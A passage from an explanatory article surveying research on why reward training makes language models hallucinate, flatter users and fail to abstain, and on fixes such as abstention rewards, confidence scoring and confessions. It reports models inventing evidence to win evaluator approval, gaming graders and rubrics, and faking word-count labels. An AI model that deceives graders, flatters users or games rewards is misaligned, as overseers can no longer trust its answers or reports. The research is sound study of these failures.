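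The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 computing students to judge answers the model gave before and after training, without saying which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the students could run the programs on their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | False-approval rate, before → after | Wrong verdicts, before → after |
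|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models improved little, if at all, at the tasks, but approval rose in every case, and people accepted many more of the false answers. Readers' verdicts became less accurate than random guessing after training with the task-specific reward model. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-approval rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase in false approvals.

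Both the original model and the one trained on reading questions invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics to defend a wrong answer, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The model trained on programming wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so the student evaluators relied more on tests. Its faulty programs could pass every one of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

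The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had little time. A specialist with a full day would probably catch more errors. But many preference datasets are made by reviewing large numbers of outputs quickly, so the time limits were fairly realistic.

#### Sycophancy in newer models

More recent studies suggest preference training is only part of the explanation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. Developers had pretrained the models, then trained them to imitate example responses, and then to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. Two of them, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, also had a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

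| Measure | Model | Pretrained | After imitation | After preferences | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons correct answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons correct answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
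| Agrees with the user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The first measure is how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The second covers opinions in politics, philosophy and AI research, where a neutral score would be 50%. The third tests for flattery in personal advice. Across all three, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but most of the sycophancy was present before that training.

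This doesn't fully rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. Larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example responses, and the small models may have learned some sycophancy by imitating them. For all three models, the preferred responses in the training data also scored higher than the rejected ones on Yang and colleagues' internal measure of sycophancy.

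Agreement is appropriate when a user states a true belief. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. When users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The bias therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do.

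In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and later added that a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI suspected that several changes had acted together, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the votes.

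Sycophancy varies widely among newer models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, with messages designed to provoke inappropriate agreement. The rates of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Giving the model a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate for all 14, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Training an assistant therefore doesn't produce a fixed level of sycophancy, although a model that does well on one test may still be sycophantic in a more personal setting.

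### Checkable rewards

For mathematics and programming, developers can reward correct final answers instead of responses people prefer. This removes the incentive to flatter the grader, but usually leaves the incentive to guess. "I don't know" always scores zero. If the grader approves any answer in the group of sampled responses, abstaining has a negative advantage. If it approves none, the weights don't change, so no update directly makes abstaining more likely. Wrong answers are scored the same way, but every rewarded response is an answer, so the model can learn a general habit of answering.

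*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) measured this effect in four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models trained on about 40,000 competition problems and received one point for a correct final answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

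The researchers then tested the models on questions that can't be answered. One problem gives the average of a set of consecutive positive integers after someone erases one of them. The original says that the numbers start with 1, but the researchers removed this detail. A model with standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

All four models refused less often after training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from refusing 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems to refusing 8%. Refusal rates were mostly low even before training, averaging 20% or less across the tests.

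Song and colleagues next replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals to answer them. Each cell below gives the refusal rate after standard training, then after training on the mixture.

| Unanswerable test set | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems written by people | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
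| Altered competition problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
| Factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |

The difference is good evidence that the models could still refuse but had stopped doing so because of what training rewarded. Accuracy on answerable mathematics usually fell by 5 points or less, although three models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

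Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, since the improvement carried over to factual questions. Their test can't establish this, because all the factual questions were unanswerable, so a model that refused every one would have scored 100%. OpenAI's o3-mini had altered the training problems, and a manual check found that about 87% of the alterations were correct. Some of the incorrectly altered problems were still answerable, so training penalised correct answers to them.

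Training on mathematics can also affect other tasks. Ravikumar describes a study in which Yin and colleagues gave agents requests they should decline because they lacked the right software tool, such as a request for the current time in a particular village. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with no tools involved, made the agents more likely to call tools that didn't exist. Ravikumar's explanation is that the reward teaches agents to always produce an answer. This fits the results, but Yin and colleagues saw the same increase when they prompted a model to reason without retraining it. Reasoning itself may therefore contribute, which also makes it harder to interpret the 24% average loss of abstention in the study by Kirichenko and colleagues discussed earlier.

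OpenAI's figures for its own reasoning models show a similar pattern. Its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The earlier o1 model answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. o3 answered 59% correctly but hallucinated on 33%, which OpenAI attributed to the model making more claims overall. The smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and hallucinated on 48%. These models differ in size and training data as well as reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

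GPT-5-mini, a later model that also reasons before answering, declined far more questions than o4-mini and gave far fewer wrong answers in the SimpleQA results described earlier. Reasoning models can therefore keep the ability to abstain, but OpenAI hasn't isolated which change in training restored it.

Checkable rewards may not remove sycophancy either. Yang and colleagues measured the largest rise in OLMo 3's opinion sycophancy, 11.7 points, in the final training stage, which used checkable rewards. They couldn't trace the cause because the published data for this stage contains no responses. A checkable reward can also still be a poor grader. Wen and colleagues trained a model to program using only unit tests as the reward, and its faulty programs became more convincing.

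### Judge models and rubrics

Essays, reports and medical advice rarely have a single answer to check. Developers can instead have a judge model score them against a rubric, a written list of what a good response should contain. The model in training then learns to produce whatever the rubric rewards, which may include things the rubric's author didn't intend.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some rubrics encouraged it. The one for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, the researchers trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite.

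After 1,000 GRPO steps, models trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposing rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral rubric. The gap between the emphasised and opposing rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at step 1,000, and all 20 pairs differed in the expected direction.

The effect is small, and the researchers picked these 20 qualities from 3,602 because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. Another 20, chosen at random, produced differences in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree with false claims, but it doesn't show that most rubrics do.

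Rubrics can also reward unsupported detail. Suppose a rubric lists ten facts that a report should contain, gives a point for each, and deducts nothing for errors. A model can reliably state six of them and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. With an accurate judge, adding four guesses gains one point and introduces three false statements on average. If the judge accepts 40% of false statements, each guess earns an average of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55 points, so the four guesses gain 2.2 points with the same number of false statements.

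Deducting points for errors helps less when the judge misses some of them. With a perfect judge, any penalty above a third of a point would make these guesses lose points on average. The lenient judge catches an error in only 45% of guesses and approves the other 55%, so the penalty has to be more than 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2 points.

The size of this effect in real models is less certain. Fabricated statistics persuaded Wen and colleagues' evaluators, which shows that invented detail can win people's approval. Wen and colleagues also cite a study by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on votes from an online forum learned to write longer but worse responses. Neither study involved training a model with a judge and a rubric for long answers. A direct test would compare rubrics with and without a penalty for unsupported claims, then have experts count the false statements in the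 resulting answers.

### When training reduces falsehoods

An imperfect grader can still improve a model if it favours true answers often enough. Yang and colleagues followed three models, and preference training made two of them less likely to abandon correct answers. The rate fell by 5.4 points for SmolLM3 and 5.8 for Tülu 3. In SmolLM3, this only partly reversed an earlier rise. The rate was 24.5% after mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and imitation, then rose to 53.4% after imitation and was still 42.6% in the released model. Training for honesty has also made some commercial models better at abstaining.

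When Wen and colleagues repeated their training with a reward for actual correctness, performance improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This strongly suggests that the faulty reward caused the original problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Even a small change to the grader can help. Sharma and colleagues changed the input to Claude 2's reward model by adding a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. This version chose less sycophantic responses when used to pick the best of many. They also tried an ideal grader that always preferred the truth. For the hardest misconceptions, with 4,096 responses to choose from, the original reward model chose a sycophantic one about 75% of the time and the ideal grader about 25%. The ideal grader presumably failed only when all 4,096 responses were sycophantic.

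That limit also applies to the question at the start of this section, which the model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts. Cutting the false-approval rate from 2% to 0.1% would still leave half of the rewarded answers false. To reduce that share to 10%, the grader could accept only about one in 9,000 false answers, a far lower error rate than the human raters and judge models described so far achieve.

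Raising the model's chance of being right is often more realistic. If access to a search engine increased that chance from 0.1% to 50%, about 2% of the rewarded answers would be false, even with the original grader. But search results can be wrong, and a grader that relies on the same mistaken page would approve the error. A developer can also leave out questions the model almost never gets right until it has improved on easier ones, although identifying the hard questions requires reliable answers for at least a sample.

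## Training models to decline or to state their confidence

Most training rewards described so far give a model nothing for admitting that it doesn't know. Researchers have tried to change this by showing models examples of good abstentions, scoring abstentions higher than errors, rewarding accurate statements of confidence, and rewarding a separate report on what went wrong. Which of these methods can work depends partly on why the model should decline.

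### Three reasons for declining

Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person who asks a friend how long they have to file a claim. A friend whose legal knowledge comes from television should say "I don't know". A corporate lawyer who isn't authorised to practise in the relevant jurisdiction might break professional rules by answering. If the person doesn't mention where the accident happened, even an expert can't give a single deadline.

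A language model may need to decline a question because it lacks the knowledge, because the question has no answer as asked, or because a policy forbids the answer. These cases need different training labels. Models know different things, so a developer has to label questions for missing knowledge separately for each model, and those labels can go out of date as training changes what the model knows. Whether a question has an answer mostly depends on the question, so one label can serve for many models. Policy refusals depend on the developer's rules, and the model may know the forbidden answer.

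All three can produce the same sentence, such as "I can't answer that", so a raw refusal rate is weak evidence of whether a model can detect gaps in its knowledge. Ravikumar leaves policy refusals out of his proposed scoring rule and assigns them to separate safety benchmarks, because counting them would distort a measurement of capability.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on answerable questions and on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Some of these have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or ask for an opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, leave out a necessary fact, or don't make clear what the user wants. For instance, one user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. For three sets of mathematics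 and science questions, the researchers created unanswerable versions by deleting everything before the final question.

Their main measure is abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A model that declined everything would have perfect recall, so they also checked precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it generally high. They define abstention broadly, including answers that express uncertainty or add caveats. The judge model that applied this definition was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, so small differences between models may be due to judging errors.

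Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing information. Model size made almost no difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 did about as well with 8 billion weights as with 405 billion. More accurate models were better at abstaining on school mathematics but worse at it on questions about recent events.

The 24% average drop in abstention after reasoning training, mentioned earlier, comes from this study. Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the limit on a reasoning model's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Raising the limit made the model, s1.1, more accurate, but its abstention did not improve and sometimes got worse. Results were similar for a second open model and mixed for OpenAI's o1.

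The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have some internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. If so, part of the remedy is to get models to act on information they already have. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision, but they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

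Kirichenko and colleagues compared Tülu 3 at successive stages of post-training. Imitation and preference training mostly improved abstention, but the final stage, which used checkable rewards, reduced it. On questions with missing facts, however, abstention recall fell sharply as soon as imitation training began. The researchers suspect that the imitation examples included too few such questions.

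AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores don't describe current models. Newer reasoning models can decline often when they lack knowledge, as GPT-5-mini does, but *When the Text Is Silent* found in 2026 that models still invent answers to questions that have no answer.

### Teaching by example

The simplest way to train abstention is to have the model imitate it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a version of a method called R-Tuning, which works as follows:

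1. The model answers each training question 256 times, with some randomness.
2. If every answer is wrong, the researchers replace the reference answer with "I don't know".
3. The model trains to imitate the resulting set of answers.

This sets a very low bar for knowledge. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. The question then keeps its original answer, and the model learns to answer a question it nearly always gets wrong. The labels also describe the model as it was before training.

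A second version trains the model to imitate its own reasoning. The researchers select an attempt that reached the right answer for each question the model can answer, and an attempt that ended in "I don't know" for each question it cannot. This avoids teaching the model to state bare facts it has no way to reach.

### Three-valued rewards

TruthRL, the researchers' own method, uses reinforcement learning with this reward:

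- +1 for a correct answer
- 0 for an abstention
- −1 for a wrong answer

This is the penalty rule with L = 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. The model doesn't need to be given the rule or calculate anything, because GRPO compares the responses within each group. Suppose a group contains one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.5, so both abstentions score above average and become more likely, although the correct answer's probability increases more. If correct answers outnumber wrong ones, the average is above zero and the abstentions become less likely.

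Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives Llama's averages over the four sets when it answered from memory. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
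| Imitating reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

TruthRL removed more than half of Llama's errors and lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. With R-Tuning, Llama abstained nearly as often, but the answers it did give were no more reliable than the untrained model's. R-Tuning still did better than plain imitation, which trained Llama to answer every question and left it wrong three quarters of the time.

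TruthRL's loss of accuracy is larger when compared with rewarding only correct answers, which gained 5.7 more points of accuracy than TruthRL but produced three times as many errors. Qwen became more cautious than Llama. With TruthRL, its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and its accuracy from 22.7% to 18.6%, and it declined more than two thirds of the questions.

When Llama received retrieved documents, TruthRL reduced its wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised its accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4%. Three-valued rewards can therefore teach a model both to decline and to use evidence better.

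#### Choosing the reward for abstaining

The researchers also trained Llama with a penalty or a bonus for abstaining. These results are for CRAG with retrieved documents. The threshold is the probability of being correct above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
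| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei, Yang and colleagues call the neutral reward the best and say that a bonus for abstaining encourages models to abstain too often. But their score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which gives abstentions no credit. If each abstention earned half a point, the model trained with the bonus would score about 52, and the one trained with the neutral reward about 49.

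Raising the reward for declining from 0 to 0.5 led the model to decline about 10 more questions in every hundred, so it gave roughly six fewer correct answers and four fewer wrong ones. These extra abstentions aren't necessarily excessive, because a model with a 75% confidence threshold should decline questions that it has about a 60% chance of getting right.

Another experiment gave a full point for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This change made the three-valued reward slightly worse, probably because the model's knowledge changed during training while the labels marking those questions stayed fixed.

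#### Declining too much

Early in training on hard questions, a model may earn the most reward under TruthRL by declining everything. This habit can be hard to unlearn, because a group consisting only of abstentions provides no learning signal for GRPO, and a model that never attempts a question can't discover reasoning that works. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, raise this as a general drawback of rewarding abstention, and think such rewards suit developers whose main aim is to teach a model to decline.

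Models can also decline questions that should be easy. After R-Tuning on CRAG, Llama declined 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and answered 2.4% correctly, down from 83.0% before training. Plain imitation also cut accuracy, to 16.3%, with no abstentions, so abstention alone doesn't explain the drop. Imitating short factual answers had apparently stopped Llama from working through the problems. Imitating its own reasoning preserved most of its accuracy (79.5%), and TruthRL reached 84.6% while declining 2.7%.

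TruthRL's training to abstain carried over less well to the hardest factual questions. Of the questions it answered without documents, the Llama model got about 30% wrong on CRAG but 66% wrong on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The model abstained more often on MuSiQue than on CRAG, but not often enough, since declining every MuSiQue question would have earned a higher reward.

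Other groups, including Ralethe and Buys (2025) and Zhai and colleagues (2026), have used similar rewards. Ravikumar, who cites both, argues that such training methods will stay isolated as long as leaderboards ignore abstention.

### Rewarding honest confidence

An abstention shows only that the model considered its chances too low. A stated confidence is more useful, because a developer or user can choose the threshold afterwards. Damani and colleagues train a model to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is:

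R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists introduced to judge probability forecasts. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer loses q².

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last expression is p² minus a penalty of (q − p)². The model controls q, so its best report is q = p, which removes the penalty. The p² term grows with the chance of being right. The model therefore gains by finding the answer most likely to be correct and by stating its chances honestly.

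Suppose a model can choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance. If it reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second. Claiming 100% confidence in the first answer lowers the expected reward to 0.20.

This reward never favours declining to answer, since the expected reward, p², is at least zero. A model with a 5% chance of being right should still, under this reward, give its best guess and state 5% confidence. Users benefit only if they see and understand that number, or if the system withholds answers with confidence below some threshold.

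#### Why the correctness term matters

Without the point for a correct answer, a model scores best by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues confirmed this by continuing to train an accurate model with the Brier term alone. The model began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration became perfect. Training only the analysis and the confidence, not the answer, prevented the collapse.

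The correctness term also has to be large enough that a model can't score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. If a correct answer earned only half a point, the expected reward for honestly reporting a confidence of p would be p² − p/2, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On a question that hard, the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores zero.

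Another common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, has no limit on its penalty, so no fixed reward for correctness can ensure that an honest attempt always scores better than a deliberate error given with zero confidence. With one point for a correct answer, the deliberate error scores better on average whenever the honest attempt has less than about a 65% chance of being right. In a test of predicting random draws from five options, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. With the Brier score, it kept making real predictions and got 34.4% right. On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic version didn't collapse and was only slightly worse than the Brier version, so the theoretical weakness doesn't always show up in practice.

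#### Results

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which provides paragraphs to reason from. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would face varying degrees of uncertainty. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A value of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

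| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Abstention reward | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
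| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone was right 63% of the time but stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer, which accounts for its error of 0.37. Adding the confidence term removed almost all of that error and lowered accuracy by one point. The model trained with the abstention reward did less well, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because it had never learned to state a confidence and was instructed never to abstain during the test.

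The confidence reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

Low calibration error doesn't prove that a model's confidence is informative. A model that reported 62% for every HotpotQA question would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its numbers wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. One way to test whether confidence is informative is to pick a correct and a wrong answer at random and see how often the correct one has the higher confidence. The correctness-only model scored 50%, the same as guessing, and the model with the confidence reward scored 69%.

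The Brier scores also suggest that most of the gain came from dropping exaggerated confidence. The average squared error fell from 0.37 to 0.21, and reporting 62% confidence for every answer would have lowered it to about 0.235. The remaining improvement came from telling stronger answers from weaker ones. The researchers' charts show confidence spread across the whole range, so the model hadn't settled on a single number.

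#### New subjects and later methods

The model's calibration carried over only partly to new subjects. Its calibration error was seven times higher on the six other datasets than on HotpotQA, though still the lowest of all the methods tested. A model's confidence in incompatible answers to the same question should add up to at most 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets.

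A single new test can also give a misleading impression of transfer. The correctness-only model appeared well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions because its stated confidence was always between 85% and 100%, and models got about 90% of those questions right.

The confidence reward also reduced calibration error in other models, but by different amounts. On HotpotQA, the error of OLMo 2 7B fell from 0.38 to 0.09, but that of the newer Qwen3-8B fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. On the other datasets, Qwen3-8B's error fell from 0.29 to 0.17.

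Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern. In one variant, the researchers first had the model imitate 500 detailed analyses of uncertainty. This extra step produced the best calibration but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then submitted an unrelated number. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

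Two papers develop the idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) still combines correctness with the Brier score but also uses confidence that the model expresses while reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the right-or-wrong label with a target based on entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over possible outcomes. The paper compares its method with one that uses the Brier score without the point for correctness, so it doesn't test Damani and colleagues' full reward.

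### When the labels contain false approvals

These methods teach a model to predict the grader's verdict, which may differ from the truth. If a grader accepts every true answer and a share m of false ones at random, the earlier approval-rate formula gives an answer with probability p of being true this chance of approval:

a = p + (1 − p)m

Under TruthRL's reward, answering earns more on average than declining when the grader is more than 50% likely to accept the answer. If the grader accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones, the model maximizes its reward by answering whenever its chance of being correct is above about 29%. If the grader accepts 50% of wrong answers, any guess that might be correct earns more reward on average than declining, so the model has no reason to decline.

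Under the confidence reward, a model does best by reporting a instead of p. If m is 0.3, a model whose answer is 40% likely to be true would learn to state 58% confidence. If the developer then measured calibration with the same grader, the model would appear perfectly calibrated, because the grader approves 58% of such answers. Only a more accurate set of labels would reveal the overconfidence.

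R-Tuning is sensitive to much lower error rates because the grader checks so many attempts at each question. If every answer to a question is false and m is only 1%, the chance that the grader accepts at least one of 256 attempts is again about 92%, and the question then counts as known. In the version that imitates the model's reasoning, the model could train on a false answer and the argument for it.

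Damani and colleagues found that checking programs were often unreliable on mathematics, which could make training unstable. They therefore kept only problems with numerical answers, which the program could check almost perfectly. Wei, Yang and colleagues regraded their CRAG results with three judge models and found similar error rates for TruthRL, from 18.2% to 20.2%. This agreement is some evidence that the judges are reliable, but it can't reveal a mistake in a reference answer that they all use. Such mistakes are common in some subjects. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, and in 57% of its virology questions.

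### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get honest information from a model even when the reward for its main answer is faulty. After answering, the model receives a request for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

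A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. Neither the confession nor its score affects the reward for the main answer. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model earns a reward for turning itself in and keeps what it gained by misbehaving.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without making them the right length, which could fool a careless grader. In its confession, it reported that it had missed the word counts.

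OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure includes cases with no violation in the total, so the share of violations that went unreported must be higher. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have concealed or missed 22% of its violations.

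OpenAI also trained a model with a deliberately weak grader for both its main answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, so their scores rose while their accuracy fell. Meanwhile, its confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly every failure to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that satisfies a grader. If this holds more generally, a grader too weak to train good answers may still train honest reports about them.

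The experiments were small, and OpenAI presents them as a proof of concept. Confessions don't stop the model from giving a false answer, but they let the developer or a monitoring system find out about it afterwards. Almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. That limits the method for factual errors, because a model confident in a wrong birthday would probably report no problem.

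## Deciding at the time of use whether to answer

A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but it can add a rule that decides which answers reach users. The system computes a confidence score for each answer and shows the answer only if the score meets a cutoff. Otherwise, the system can decline, search for more evidence, send the question to a stronger model or pass the case to a person. A system with two cutoffs can search when the score falls between them and call a person only when the score is below both.

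A score used to decide whether to answer has to rank true answers above false ones, but it doesn't have to be well calibrated. A model that reported 99% confidence in all its true answers and 95% in all its false ones would be very overconfident about the false ones, but a cutoff of 97% would separate the two perfectly.

### Confidence scores and their costs

A model gives each token a probability as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes no extra calls to the model, but the product shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 95%, a three-token answer scores 86% and a 20-token answer 36%. Averaging over tokens reduces this bias against long answers but doesn't deal with differences in wording. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, points out that many sentences can express the same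 meaning, so a model may give each phrasing a low probability even when their combined probability is high. Some companies also don't provide token probabilities. Zong and colleagues could use them with Llama 3 but not with GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Asking the model to state its confidence adds only a few tokens and works with any model. Wang and Zhang (2026) say in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that the number may reflect a learned style of communication more than real uncertainty. One remedy they describe, DiNCo, also has the model state its confidence in rival answers. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to one birthplace and 80% to another. Both can't be right, so DiNCo divides 90 by the total of 170, which gives 53%, and then averages the result with a measure of agreement between samples.

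Measuring agreement between samples extends the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answered each question twice. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) generated one answer with no randomness and ten with some, then had the model judge how many of the ten matched the first. This requires 11 answers instead of one. Comparing the first answer with the others takes ten more calls, or one if a single prompt lists them all, while comparing every pair would take 55.

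Semantic entropy uses the same samples to measure how much the model's answers vary in meaning. A smaller language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p is a group's share of the samples, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all groups. Ten samples that split 7, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 0.80, and ten that agree have an entropy of 0. A low value suggests confidence, but Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that entropy describes the whole distribution, so it doesn't directly settle whether to give a particular answer. In the example, the entropy is 0.80 whether the model gives the answer that appeared seven times or the one that appeared once.

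A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Running a probe takes very little additional computation, but training one requires access to the activations and a set of labelled answers.

The system can also search for sources and have a second model judge whether they support the answer. This is often the slowest check, because each claim may need its own search. However, the evidence comes from outside the model, so the check can catch an error that the model repeats every time. It can still fail if the search misses the relevant page.

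### Comparing the scores

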